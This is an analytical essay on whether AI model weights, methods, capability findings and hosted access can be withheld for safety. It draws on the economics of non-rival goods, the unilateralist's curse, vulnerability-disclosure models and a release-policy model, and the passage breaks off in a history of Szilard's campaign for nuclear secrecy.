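# Can non-rival knowledge be withheld on safety grounds? AI model weights, methods and capability findings

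## What non-rival and excludable mean, and what an AI developer can withhold

A good is non-rival when one person can use it without leaving less of it for others. Knowledge is the standard example because any number of people can use the same theorem or recipe, and copying it costs almost nothing. Most of what an artificial intelligence (AI) developer produces is also non-rival. A trained model is a file of numbers, the method for making it is a set of instructions, and a discovery about what the model can do may fit into one sentence.

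Developers still withhold much of this knowledge, partly for commercial advantage and partly for safety. A model that finds software flaws for a security team can also find them for an intruder, and a file can't be recalled once strangers have it. Defenders of publication point out that it lets poorer institutions build on work they could never afford and lets outside researchers look for faults. Much of the dispute is about questions of fact, since it is unclear how long anyone can keep easily copied knowledge from people who would misuse it, and whether trying to do so reduces harm. Economists developed the vocabulary for these questions long before current AI models existed.

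### Rivalry and excludability

*Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer 1990) builds a theory of economic growth on two concepts from public finance, rivalry and excludability. It treats rivalry as purely technological. One firm or person's use of a purely rival good prevents anyone else from using it, while use of a purely non-rival good limits nobody else. Excludability is the owner's ability to prevent others from using the good, and it depends on both technology and the legal system. Rival and non-rival goods can each be excludable or non-excludable, which gives four combinations.

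| | The owner can keep others out | The owner cannot, or only at too high a cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Conventional goods, such as a loaf of bread | A parking space at a shopping centre |
| **Non-rival** | Computer code under copyright or encryption | Basic scientific research |

A parking space is rival because it holds only one car at a time, but it is not practically excludable when guarding it would cost more than it is worth. Computer code is non-rival because any number of people can run the same program at once, but copyright law or copy protection can exclude them. A non-rival good can therefore be withheld, but someone has to create the exclusion and maintain it. Holding a loaf of bread keeps it from everyone else, while holding a file does not, because there may be a second copy on another machine.

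Romer called technology a non-rival, partially excludable good. It is partially excludable because, in his model, an inventor who patents a widget can fully prevent others from making or selling widgets, but cannot prevent another inventor from reading the patent application and learning something that helps in designing a "wodget".

He also separated designs from skills. A design exists independently of any object, whereas the ability to add belongs to a person, who cannot be in two places or solve many problems at once. He argued that although a design must be stored on something, such as paper or a disk, copying it costs a trivial amount compared with creating it, while training a second person to add costs as much as training the first. An AI company has both designs and skills, and the difference matters when it tries to keep them.

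The mathematics behind the theory is short. Let A stand for the non-rival inputs to production and X for the complete list of rival ones. To double output, a firm needs to double only X:

F(A, λX) = λF(A, X)

Here F gives the output and λ is any multiple greater than one. In Romer's example, a firm uses 10,000 hours of engineering time to design a disk drive, then makes 100,000 drives a year with a factory and 100 workers. A second factory with another 100 workers doubles production with no more engineering time. If the firm also improves the design, output more than doubles. For an AI company, A includes the trained model and X includes chips and electricity. A second data centre of the same size lets the company answer about twice as many queries without training the model again.

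The equation implies that somebody who obtains A by theft, leak or gift avoids the whole expense of creating it but still needs X. Jones's review of Romer's work, *Paul Romer* (2019), uses the example of a new antibiotic. Any number of laboratories can follow the same instructions at once, but each needs its own rare ingredients, expert chemists and equipment. A developer can therefore lose control of the instructions without losing control of the antibiotic, so long as the other inputs stay scarce.

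### Why exclusion is incomplete

Almost three decades before that theory of growth, the economist Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, concluded that competitive markets would not put the right amount of effort into invention, largely because information is difficult to trade. Sending information often costs very little, so without special legal protection any single buyer can reproduce it and destroy the seller's monopoly. The owner can avoid this by keeping the information for their own use. Arrow thought this wasteful for society, and possibly not much use to the owner either, since others might be better placed to exploit it.

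Law only partly solves the problem. Arrow observed that productive use of information tends to reveal some of it. A company that sells a model's answers, for instance, gives its customers thousands of examples of how the model behaves. Employees who change jobs also take what they know with them. Property rights in information are harder to define than rights in a physical object such as a car, because someone must state where one item of information ends and a similar one begins. A training technique that a rival has altered in two places may or may not be the same technique.

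Another of Arrow's examples applies directly to findings about AI, because it shows how knowing that something works can help other people decide where to look. Suppose elaborate tests show that a metal resists high heat. In principle, the discoverer could charge everyone who uses the metal for its heat resistance. But a second inventor who hears about the result may start examining chemically related metals, and so use the discovery without using the original metal. Arrow wrote that patent laws would have to be "unimaginably complex and subtle" for the discoverer to collect payment for such uses.

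Buyers cannot know what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and once they have it they have no reason to pay. Arrow noted that this problem disappears if the seller keeps enforceable rights over how the information is used. Otherwise buyers must guess its value, perhaps from what similar information has been worth in the past. Withholding a result on safety grounds creates the same problem. A legislator or outside scientist who hears that a result is too dangerous to publish cannot assess the claim without seeing the result, and the developer's reason for withholding it is also a reason not to show it to them.

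Arrow did not regard all this leakage as a defect, because once information exists, and if passing it on costs nothing, it is efficient to give it to everybody free. Any barrier then prevents some useful application. But free distribution gives nobody an incentive to pay for the research, so a market economy supports invention through property rights. To the extent that those rights work, people use the invention too little.

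This is the strongest economic argument for openness, and it applies to most of what AI developers know. It assumes that one more user does no serious damage to third parties, which is reasonable for disk drives and heat-resistant metals. If another copy may go to someone who will attack a hospital's computers, the efficient price of that copy is no longer zero. That alone does not justify withholding, because legitimate users who go without still lose out, and formal models of delay are needed to work out when the harm avoided exceeds their loss.

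### Four things a developer can hold back

"Closed" and "open" are rough words for a decision with several parts. A developer can withhold a model's weights, the methods that produced it, findings about its capabilities, and use of the model. These differ in how much a copy costs, what else a recipient needs, and whether the developer can undo a release.

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its output for a given input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A model whose weights anyone may download is called an open-weight model; Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, distinguishes these models from open-source ones because developers who publish weights usually keep their training code and data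 private. Some also attach restrictive licences.

Copying the weights of even a very large model can take only hours. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the Chinese company's announcement of its largest model, gives the number of parameters as 2.8 trillion. At one byte per parameter, the file would hold 2.8 terabytes, or 22.4 trillion bits, and a line carrying 1 gigabit per second would transfer it in 22,400 seconds, or about 6.2 hours. The real file is smaller. The *Kimi K3* model card lists the weights in a four-bit format, which would cut the time to a little over three hours if it applied throughout.

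Training a large model takes months, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading one at hundreds of millions of dollars. Romer treated designs as if people could copy them for free. He admitted that this was an idealisation, but it is very nearly true of a trained model's weights.

A company can also protect its weights by limiting how fast data leaves its network. At no more than 10 megabits per second, the same 2.8 terabytes would take about 26 days to transfer, giving the security staff that long to notice. This is a technological form of excludability, and it doesn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a hard drive.

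Anyone who receives the weights needs machines to run them. For K3, Moonshot AI recommends a linked system of 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips on which large models run. A hobbyist with a laptop therefore cannot run the model at full speed, but a company, government or criminal group that can rent capacity from a cloud provider can. The recipient also needs people who can get the model running. Developers that publish weights often help with this. Moonshot AI, for example, worked with the maintainers of open-source software so that outsiders could run K3 reliably.

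No developer can recall weights after publishing them. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a significant barrier to casual misuse. This will not stop a determined person if somebody has kept a copy or posted it elsewhere. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists the inability to withdraw access or monitor use among the distinctive properties of downloadable models. Users can also switch off any safety software that ships with the weights, which *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes as trivial, and they can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. If the developer fixes a fault, it cannot make anybody install the fix.

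Methods are the instructions for producing a model: its architecture, the selection of training data, the sequence of training stages, and the code that coordinates thousands of chips. They are even easier to copy than weights, since a technical report is a small document, but much harder to use, because the recipient must first gather the data and pay for a training run. Methods are therefore of little use to a lone wrongdoer but very useful to a rival laboratory. Moonshot AI claims that the new architecture of K3, with better data and training recipes, improved scaling efficiency by a factor of about 2.5 over its previous model, K2. If the claim is right, a competitor who adopted all of these changes could get considerably more from the same computing power.

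Engineers learn which settings fail and what an unhealthy training run looks like, but much of this is hard to write down, so part of a method stays unwritten. Such know-how resembles Romer's ability to add. It is rival, because an engineer can work in only one place at a time. A company can keep it for as long as it keeps the engineer, who may later take it to a competitor. Know-how can also be lost, and Jones mentions Roman concrete as an idea that people forgot and had to invent again. But a company cannot take back a published method, just as it cannot take back published weights.

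Developers decide separately whether to release methods and weights. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) lists what the company released with the K3 weights: a technical report, fast routines for one part of the model's calculations, a library for communication between chips, and tools for running AI agents at scale. Many open-weight releases include much less. A developer can also describe a technique in a paper without ever publishing a model that uses it.

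Capability findings are results about what a model can do or has discovered. They range from a particular flaw that a model has found in a web browser to the fact that models can now find such flaws. A finding can be passed on in a sentence, so limits on network traffic will not contain it. A full description of an unrepaired flaw may be enough for anyone with ordinary programming skill to exploit it, but the news that a capability exists helps only those who can try to reproduce it, like Arrow's second inventor with the related metals.

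People cannot unlearn a finding, but some findings lose their value. A description of a software flaw is of little use to an attacker once every affected user has installed the repair. The knowledge that a capability is attainable does not expire like this, and it is also the hardest to conceal, because a company reveals it by selling access to a capable model. For example, in mid-July 2026 Moonshot AI published the size of its K3 model, an outline of its architecture and its test results, and promised the weights by 27 July. In the interim it withheld the weights but let every competitor know that an open model of this size could come close to the best closed ones.

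The fourth thing is use of the model. Under hosted access, people use a model that runs on the developer's servers, while the developer keeps the weights and can monitor the use or end it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "hosted access" more narrowly, for apps and websites such as the image generator Midjourney. It lists separately access through a programming interface, where customers' own software sends requests to the model, as with Anthropic's Claude 4. In both cases, users receive the model's answers but not its weights.

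Hosted use of a model is more rival than the model itself, because each answer occupies chips for a time. *Beyond Private or Public* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) classifies language models as quasi-public goods, since they serve millions of people at almost no extra cost per user but their owner can exclude anyone. Its framework includes a congestion point at which one person's use begins to interfere with another's, and this limit deserves more weight than the paper's phrase "near-zero marginal cost" gives it. Moonshot AI charges $15 for every million tokens (fragments of words) that K3 writes, and although a price is not a cost, the service is clearly different from a file that can be copied for free. A developer can therefore ration use in a way that it cannot ration published knowledge.

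A hosted customer needs little more than an account, some money and a question. This makes hosted access the most convenient route for an unskilled person, including an unskilled criminal. It is also the only one of the four routes that a developer can largely reverse. The developer can close the account, tighten the safeguards for all users the same day, or shut the model down. Hosted access also avoids Arrow's paradox, because customers can try the product before they pay much for it, without acquiring it.

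The developer cannot take back answers it has already delivered, and others can use those answers for distillation. In distillation, a "student" model is trained on the outputs of a "teacher" model and acquires some of its abilities. The student's owner does not need access to the teacher's weights. Distillation is a modern instance of the leak that Arrow described, in which productive use of information reveals part of it. Hosted access therefore partly shares a capability even when the weights are perfectly secure.

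### Secrecy for profit and secrecy for safety

Most thinking about trade secrets and patents concerns firms that want to earn back what they spent. Such a firm can tolerate some copying. In Romer's model, the inventor needs benefits that are only partially excludable. Widget sales must cover the cost of the design, but they can do so even if the design also helps the maker of wodgets. A firm may still recover its costs if imitators take a tenth of its customers, and a lead of a year or two over competitors may be enough.

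The success of secrecy for safety depends on who obtains the knowledge, and may hardly depend on how many people do. A single copy of a model could defeat the purpose of secrecy if it reached a capable group intending a serious attack, whereas unauthorised copies at a thousand hospitals and universities might do no harm. Arrow observed that any one purchaser can destroy a monopoly, and a thief who posts the weights online can likewise end the developer's control over who has them.

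The law is also a weaker means of exclusion when the purpose is safety. A company can sue a competitor that sells its software, and the competitor has customers and money to lose. But the people a safety policy most needs to exclude are criminals and hostile governments, and a licence agreement will not deter them. Developers therefore have to rely more on technical barriers, guarded premises and careful choice of who gets access.

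Safety sometimes requires less secrecy than commercial advantage does. If the wrong actor gets the weights without the chips to run them, or a method without the people to apply it, they may be unable to do much with what they have. If the danger lies in a set of software flaws, the developer needs to keep them secret only until they are fixed, whereas a firm would like to keep its advantage indefinitely. The delay a developer can count on depends on measured rates of leakage and on how quickly others reach the same capability independently.

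It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a developer withholds its weights to protect revenue or to prevent attacks, because both motives lead to many of the same steps. A developer may have both reasons, or may give the second in public because it sounds better. To know which reason would have been sufficient, an outsider needs to know how dangerous the model is, and developers often withhold that information too.

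## Theory: what has to be true for withholding to reduce harm

Keeping knowledge secret prevents harm only while the people who would misuse it cannot get it, or something nearly as good, another way. Secrecy also keeps the knowledge from some people who would have used it for protection. Economists, philosophers and security researchers have modelled different parts of this problem. Their models show which facts determine whether a company should publish a particular AI system, but they cannot settle the question.

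### Independent discovery

Suppose five developers are each trying to build the same dangerous capability, and each would need 18 months on average. If their times are independent and exponentially distributed, the first of them will succeed after an average of 3.6 months.

An exponential distribution describes a search with a constant chance of success. A developer who has failed for a year is as likely to succeed next month as one who started yesterday. The rate of success, λ, is one divided by the average time, so here it is 1/18 per month. When several independent searches run at once, their rates add up:

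average time to the first success = 1 / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)

With five developers, the expected time until the first one succeeds is 1 / (5/18), or 3.6 months. The chance that all five have failed after a year is under 4%, compared with 51% for a single developer. The same rule applies to one adversary with several routes to a capability, such as theft and a rival's release. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses it this way in a model of AI release.

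The 3.6-month figure depends on both assumptions. Suppose instead that each developer's time is equally likely to fall anywhere between 12 and 24 months. The mean is still 18 months, but the first of the five now takes 14 months on average, because no developer can finish in under 12.

The first developer also finishes later when the developers' efforts are correlated. Suppose all five are waiting for the same new generation of chips, which takes 12 months on average to arrive, and each then needs an average of 6 more months of independent work. Each developer still takes 18 months on average, but the first one finishes after an average of 12 + 6/5 = 13.2 months.

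Once one developer has succeeded, secrecy is less useful if developers' efforts are correlated. With five independent developers, the second success comes an average of 4.5 months after the first (18 months divided by the four remaining developers). If they were all waiting for the same chips, it comes after only 1.5 months, because the other four now have the chips too. In that case, the first developer gains very little time by keeping quiet. Leading AI companies use many of the same published methods and recruit from one another, so their efforts are probably correlated, although it is hard to say by how much.

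### The unilateralist's curse

Independent discovery would matter less if every discoverer also kept quiet, but each decides separately. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that this leads to too many releases even when everyone is trying to do what is best for the world.

Suppose ten actors hold a finding whose release would do more harm than good, and each has a 5% chance of misjudging this and publishing. If p is the chance of one such error and N is the number of actors, the chance that at least one of them publishes is:

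1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

Nobody in this example has to be selfish or biased. In the model of Bostrom and colleagues, each actor's estimate is the true value of the release plus a random error, which is as likely to be too low as too high. The average of the estimates would be close to the truth, but the most optimistic actor decides whether the release happens. The highest of several estimates is usually too high, which is also why the winner of an auction tends to overpay.

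One of their historical examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia, which many people in the mid-nineteenth century could have done. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin released a few, judging that they would do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

The 40% figure also assumes that the actors make their mistakes independently. If all ten rely on the same risk assessment, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance of a mistaken release falls towards 5%.

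Bostrom and colleagues propose that actors in this position should become less willing to act alone. One of the three ways they suggest is for the actors to share their data and reasoning, which may resolve the disagreement. This is awkward when the information itself is the hazard, because discussing whether to spread it spreads it.

Each actor can also correct its own estimate by asking what the release would be worth if everyone else had judged it harmful. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, a lone actor should go ahead whenever its estimate is above zero, but the threshold rises to 0.54 standard deviations with two actors and to 1 with four. Sufficiently rational actors could avoid the curse this way without speaking to each other, though Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people can do the calculation. The online essay *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* similarly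 argues that people wrongly treat the curse as a flaw of collective action that applies to every kind of agent.

The remaining suggestion is to leave beliefs alone and change only behaviour: "comply in action, defy in thought." The group could follow an existing law or take a majority vote. In the example with ten actors, at least six would have to make the same mistake for the vote to go wrong, and the chance of that is about three in a million if their errors are independent. Actors who cannot hold a vote can each act on their best guess of how one would have gone. Even letting the tallest member decide would remove the bias, though it would not protect the group from that member's poor judgement.

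Deference can also suppress good releases. If all ten actors had to agree, and each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly refusing, a beneficial release would be blocked 40% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues accept this and treat a mistaken veto as the unilateralist's curse in reverse. Majority voting makes both errors less likely when actors' mistakes are independent, but not when most of the voters share a prejudice or an interest.

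Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most of the officials with access to the documents presumably thought leaking them was wrong, so an imaginary vote among those officials would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is not at all clear that universal conformity would have improved history, and the online essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them.

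They reply that people may remember the successful mavericks and forget the others, and that a wider electorate might have supported Ellsberg. They also suggest that earlier societies were too deferential for other reasons, so the curse may have pushed them closer to the right amount of independent action. Modern science rewards originality, so it may need more restraint. These replies show that the curse is real, but not that any particular field publishes too much. In AI, the choice of electorate would be especially contentious, because the few companies able to release a dangerous model have money at stake, and millions of people could be affected.

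### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

So far we have assumed that a release causes harm. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the factors that determine whether publishing research will increase or reduce its misuse. It leaves out the scientific and economic benefits of openness, so publishing could still be worthwhile even if it increases misuse overall.

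The first consideration for attackers is counterfactual possession, which means whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or getting it from other attackers. They also need to be able to understand and apply the research, which may contain everything needed for an attack or only a small part. Defensive research can help attackers too, since they can learn from a detector's design what to avoid.

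Researchers often also defend publishing on the grounds that another group will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should leave this out of the decision and ask what they would want the whole field to do. If five laboratories each publish because they expect the other four to, their expectation causes the release. This is a good rule for a field that can coordinate, but a company can't delay the release any further by following it if its competitors will publish regardless.

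For defenders, too, the benefit of disclosure depends on whether they would have had the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. A warning is redundant if everyone already knows about the danger. The benefit also depends on how many people will work on a defence after the disclosure, whether an effective defence exists, and how hard it is to spread. A website's owner can change its code for all users at once, while a new type of lock protects people only after they have fitted it.

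A publication most helps people who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone," and it differs for each part of an AI release. A scientific insight helps strong teams that could not quite have reached it on their own. Code is more useful to weaker teams, since strong ones could rebuild it from the paper. Weights are especially useful to people who can't afford the training run.

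The case for disclosing software flaws is relatively strong because a vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. The case is weaker for mechanical locks. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility because the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks. The case is weaker still for nuclear engineering, because the design of a uranium-enrichment centrifuge does not help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

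Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publication does in computer security. Their main reason is that AI misuse tends to exploit useful social habits. For example, criminals had recently used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and a software patch cannot stop people from recognising each other by voice.

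Automatic detection is a partial answer. "Defending Against Neural Fake News", which introduced the fake news generator Grover, reports that after a detector had filtered Grover's output, the remaining articles were harder to catch unless the detector could train on many of them. A detector for faked voices might also have to monitor private calls. Where the defenders are large technology companies, they are also the most likely to have found the insight without anyone publishing it.

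Their examples were mostly fake text and fake voices, the main worries at the time. A model that finds software flaws is different because the defence is often an ordinary patch. The case for disclosure is therefore stronger here by their criteria, as long as somebody writes the patches and people install them.

### The best delay for a software flaw

Someone who finds a flaw in a vendor's software can publish it immediately, keep it secret, or give the vendor time to fix it before publishing. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, worked out how long the delay should be. In their model, a social planner sets a protected period during which the flaw stays secret, and the vendor chooses when to release the patch.

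The vendor typically patches more slowly than is best for society, probably because it pays for the patch while its customers suffer much of the damage from attacks. The planner therefore hurries the vendor by setting a shorter protected period than it would if the vendor's speed were fixed. In some cases the patch comes out at the same time as the disclosure.

When Arora, Telang and Xu extended the model to let the vendor choose the patch's quality, which affects how many users install it, they found that a longer delay did not always produce a better patch. They also considered users who can protect themselves without a patch, for instance by switching off the faulty feature. This option lets the planner shorten the delay further, but it can raise the total damage, because users who can protect themselves leave those who cannot worse off.

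*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* combines records from SecurityFocus and CERT, an organisation that coordinates the handling of software flaws. Its results suggest that the pressure of disclosure leads vendors to release patches sooner.

A patch can itself be a disclosure, because attackers can learn from it that every machine without the patch has a flaw. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models this as a game between vendors, users and a hacker, and finds that disclosure can be the best policy only when the hacker can search for unknown flaws with little effort. Otherwise the patch reveals a flaw the hacker would have struggled to find. If AI makes these searches easier, this condition is more likely to hold.

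The comparison with AI release is imperfect because publishing one flaw puts pressure on one vendor, who knows what to fix, while publishing a model that finds flaws puts pressure on thousands of vendors at once. Many of them are volunteers, and no deadline will make them all work faster. The calculation has to include the time they need as well as the time attackers need.

### Who withholding delays

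Commey's model does this. A laboratory has already built an AI system that is useful for both attack and defence, and a social planner ranks the ways of releasing it. Three groups of people might use it:

- Sophisticated adversaries, such as a state agency or an organised criminal group, have the means to pursue substitutes. They can steal the weights, distil a hosted model, buy access through intermediaries, or use a comparable foreign release.
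- Opportunistic adversaries have few such options, but there are more of them when public access is cheap.
- Distributed defenders are the many independent maintainers and organisations that protect software, each familiar with systems that the others don't know.

The laboratory can choose among four policies. Under controlled access, people use the system only through a hosted or gated service. Under a defender-first window, selected defenders receive it before the public does. The laboratory can also publish the weights immediately, either with default safeguards or with minimal restrictions. Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries can remove the safeguards but that many opportunistic ones will not.

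The planner adds up the benefits of each policy over time and subtracts the harm, giving less weight to later years. Harm grows more than proportionally with the gap between what sophisticated adversaries and defenders can do, and opportunistic misuse adds further harm. The planner also subtracts a one-time penalty for irreversible losses, which is higher for open weights because nobody can recall them.

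Under controlled access, each group looks for an adequate substitute, and the time this takes follows an exponential distribution. Commey sets the rate at 0.95 per year for sophisticated adversaries (λ_S) and 0.70 for defenders (λ_D), so the average times are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. Restriction gives sophisticated adversaries an access advantage exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do (λ_S > λ_D).

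The proof takes one line. If ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, a group with substitution rate λ can expect this much discounted time with the capability:

A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

A rises with λ, so the faster group always has the higher A. At Commey's discount rate of 0.35 per year, sophisticated adversaries get 2.09 discounted years and defenders get 1.90. Immediate release would give both groups the maximum of 2.86. In this example, restriction delays both groups, but it delays defenders more.

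A policymaker may care more about the effect at a particular date. Let q be the usefulness of the capability to a group. Release adds qe^(−λt) to the group's expected benefit at t years, because e^(−λt) is the chance that the group would otherwise still have no substitute. With the same rates and q = 1 for every group, release adds 0.39 units for sophisticated adversaries and 0.50 for defenders at one year. It adds nearly a full unit for opportunistic adversaries, who have almost no other way to get the capability.

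This result can easily reverse. If defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 per year and sophisticated adversaries at 0.2, the adversaries gain about 3.7 times as much from release as the defenders do. Adversaries who find substitutes faster than defenders can also gain more from release if the capability is much more useful for attack than for defence.

### When release beats control

An access advantage for adversaries doesn't by itself make release the better policy. To find where the ranking changes, Commey uses a simpler version of the model in which harm is proportional to capability. As sophisticated adversaries become faster at finding substitutes, controlled access prevents less of the harm they do, while nothing else in the comparison changes. There may therefore be a threshold speed above which release is better:

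λ* = ρθ / (1 − θ)

θ is how much worse release would be than control if sophisticated adversaries could never find a substitute, divided by the total harm they would do if they had the capability from the first day. If θ is 0.5, the threshold at Commey's discount rate is 0.35 per year, so release is better whenever adversaries need less than about 2.9 years on average to find a substitute. If θ is 0.75, release is better only when they need less than about 11 months on average.

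The threshold exists only if θ lies between zero and one. Severe opportunistic misuse or irreversible damage can make control better than release, however quickly sophisticated adversaries can get a substitute. Release can be better even when those adversaries have no substitute, if the benefits of openness are large enough. A larger contribution from independent defenders lowers the threshold, provided that release reaches enough defenders who would otherwise lack access.

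If a hostile state already has an equivalent system, withholding this one from the public does not reduce that state's capability. Withholding may still be worthwhile, but only if the opportunistic misuse and irreversible losses it prevents outweigh the protection and other benefits that release would provide.

### The chance that a head start works

A defender-first window is a compromise between control and immediate release. In Project Glasswing, for example, Anthropic released a model early to selected defenders. But early access protects nobody until defenders have found the flaws and deployed the fixes. They gain an exclusive head start only if they finish this before sophisticated adversaries obtain a substitute and before the public release.

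Let μ be the rate at which selected defenders deploy protection, λ the rate at which sophisticated adversaries find a substitute, and τ the length of the window in years. If the two times are independent and exponential, the chance of success is:

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The first part is the chance that the defenders win the race if it has no time limit, and the second is the chance that somebody wins before the window closes. In Commey's baseline, μ is 2.5 and λ is 0.95, so defenders need about five months on average and adversaries a little over a year. For a one-year window:

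2.5/3.45 × (1 − e^(−3.45)) = 0.725 × 0.968 ≈ 70%

Now suppose that defenders need two years on average and adversaries need three months, so that μ is 0.5 and λ is 4:

0.5/4.5 × (1 − e^(−4.5)) = 0.111 × 0.989 ≈ 11%

The window is a year long in both cases, so its length is a poor guide to how much protection it gives. Extending it would not help much, since even an unlimited window would succeed only 72% of the time in the first example and 11% in the second. Faster deployment has a much larger effect. If the slow defenders could deploy at the baseline rate of 2.5, their chance of success would rise from 11% to about 38%.

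The formula describes one representative deployment. It leaves out failed repairs and recipients who leak the model. It also has no term for coverage, so a success that protects three large companies counts the same as one that protects every hospital in a country. Commey represents coverage separately and recommends tying the public release to tested patches and protected systems.

### How the four policies rank

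Commey then ranked the policies by computer, first at the baseline values and then at 2,048 combinations of values for thirteen inputs, including the speed of substitution, the amount of opportunistic misuse and the benefits of openness.

| Policy | Welfare at the baseline (higher is better) | Share of the 2,048 combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | 43.6% |
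| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Commey chose illustrative parameters and did not estimate them from data, so the shares are not probabilities. Safeguarded open weights came first in 43.6% of the combinations Commey tried, or about 890, but this share does not account for how likely those combinations are in the real world. Some of the wins are also very small. The defender-first window won 642 combinations, 118 of them by less than 0.01 units, when the median margin across all combinations was 0.227.

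The shares depend strongly on the bounds chosen for the inputs, so an analyst could make controlled access look like a rare exception or a leading option without changing the equations. When Commey narrowed the range of every input, controlled access was best in only 7.7% of combinations. With wider ranges it was best in 32.3%, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%. The share for minimally restricted weights rose from 0.5% with the narrower ranges to 10.6% with the wider ones.

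How the ranking changes with each input is more informative than the totals. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of combinations when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it was in the highest. Its share changed less with the speed of adversary substitution, falling from 25.3% in the slowest quarter to 12.9% in the fastest. The share for safeguarded open weights rose from 26.8% to 60.4% as independent defenders became more productive. If these patterns hold outside the model, the argument that well-funded adversaries will get the capability anyway is incomplete, because it leaves out how many unskilled attackers a release would enable and whether the extra defenders would do useful work.

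Removable safeguards can be worthwhile for a similar reason. In the baseline, they deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and make legitimate defensive work 13% less effective. They don't stop a state agency, but they may still prevent more harm than they cause. When there is little opportunistic misuse to deter, the loss to defensive work can outweigh the benefit.

The planner's ranking may differ from the laboratory's. A company that earns subscription revenue from controlled access has a reason to restrict access more than society would want, especially if it does not benefit from the protections outsiders would have built. A company that wants its model to become an industry standard may release too much, since other people bear the harms of misuse.

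Commey also assumes that the groups find substitutes independently, but a foreign laboratory that publishes comparable weights gives them to everyone on the same day. The result about average access still holds, because it depends only on each group's own average time. The harm calculation may not, because it depends on how often one group has the capability while the other lacks it. The window formula has a related weakness, because deploying a patch may show attackers where the flaw was and so speed up the substitution that defenders are trying to stay ahead of.

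In the model, an actor either has an adequate substitute or has none, so a weaker system that finds half of the same flaws counts as none. The baseline also assumes that everyone can use published weights immediately. In a variation with delays after release, immediate safeguarded release beat the defender-first window only when defenders put the weights to effective use sooner than sophisticated adversaries did.

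Nobody has yet measured most of the quantities in the theoretical model, including the time a sophisticated adversary takes to obtain an adequate substitute, the time from receiving an AI model to deploying working protection, and the number of attackers who could act only after an easy public release. Observed lags between closed and open AI models could help estimate the substitution rates, but these are lags in test scores. A criminal group or a hospital may need more time, since it may have to find chips and skilled staff before it can use a model.

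## Historical cases: secrecy in nuclear physics, cryptography and biology

Scientists have tried to withhold dangerous knowledge before, and some left enough letters and reports for historians to reconstruct what happened. For each attempt, we can ask what they withheld, from whom, for how long, and whether and how it got out. A few physicists with no authority over anyone else began the best-documented attempt.

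### Szilard's campaign for silence

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began thinking about nuclear chain reactions in 1933. In a chain reaction, a neutron strikes an atomic nucleus and releases more neutrons, which do the same to other nuclei. Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists should share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, a history based on the participants' papers and on interviews, leading British physicists thought the reaction unworkable, suspected Szilard of wanting money from the patent, and found the idea of scientific secrecy alien.

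They were right about the reactions Szilard then had in mind. But in January 1939 he learned that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them, a process called fission. Fission could sustain a chain reaction only if each splitting nucleus released enough neutrons. Only two groups were then trying to measure how many were released, one at Columbia University in New York and one under Frédéric Joliot in Paris. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia, to keep fission work secret, but Fermi dismissed the request with "Nuts!"

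On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot that he might later send a cable asking for silence. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that every nuclear physics laboratory was probably working on fission, but did not mention secrecy. No cable came in the following weeks, so the Paris group published. Its finding that fission releases neutrons appeared in *Nature* on 16 March. The Columbia physicists, who had independently found the same thing, sent their papers to the *Physical Review* that day, then asked the journal to hold them.

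The number of neutrons per fission was still unpublished, and Szilard thought it worth keeping secret. He and his friends proposed that authors still send papers to journals to establish priority, but that the journals not print them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists promised their support, a rival group in Washington agreed to withhold its results, and the editor of the *Physical Review* joined. Niels Bohr agreed too, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

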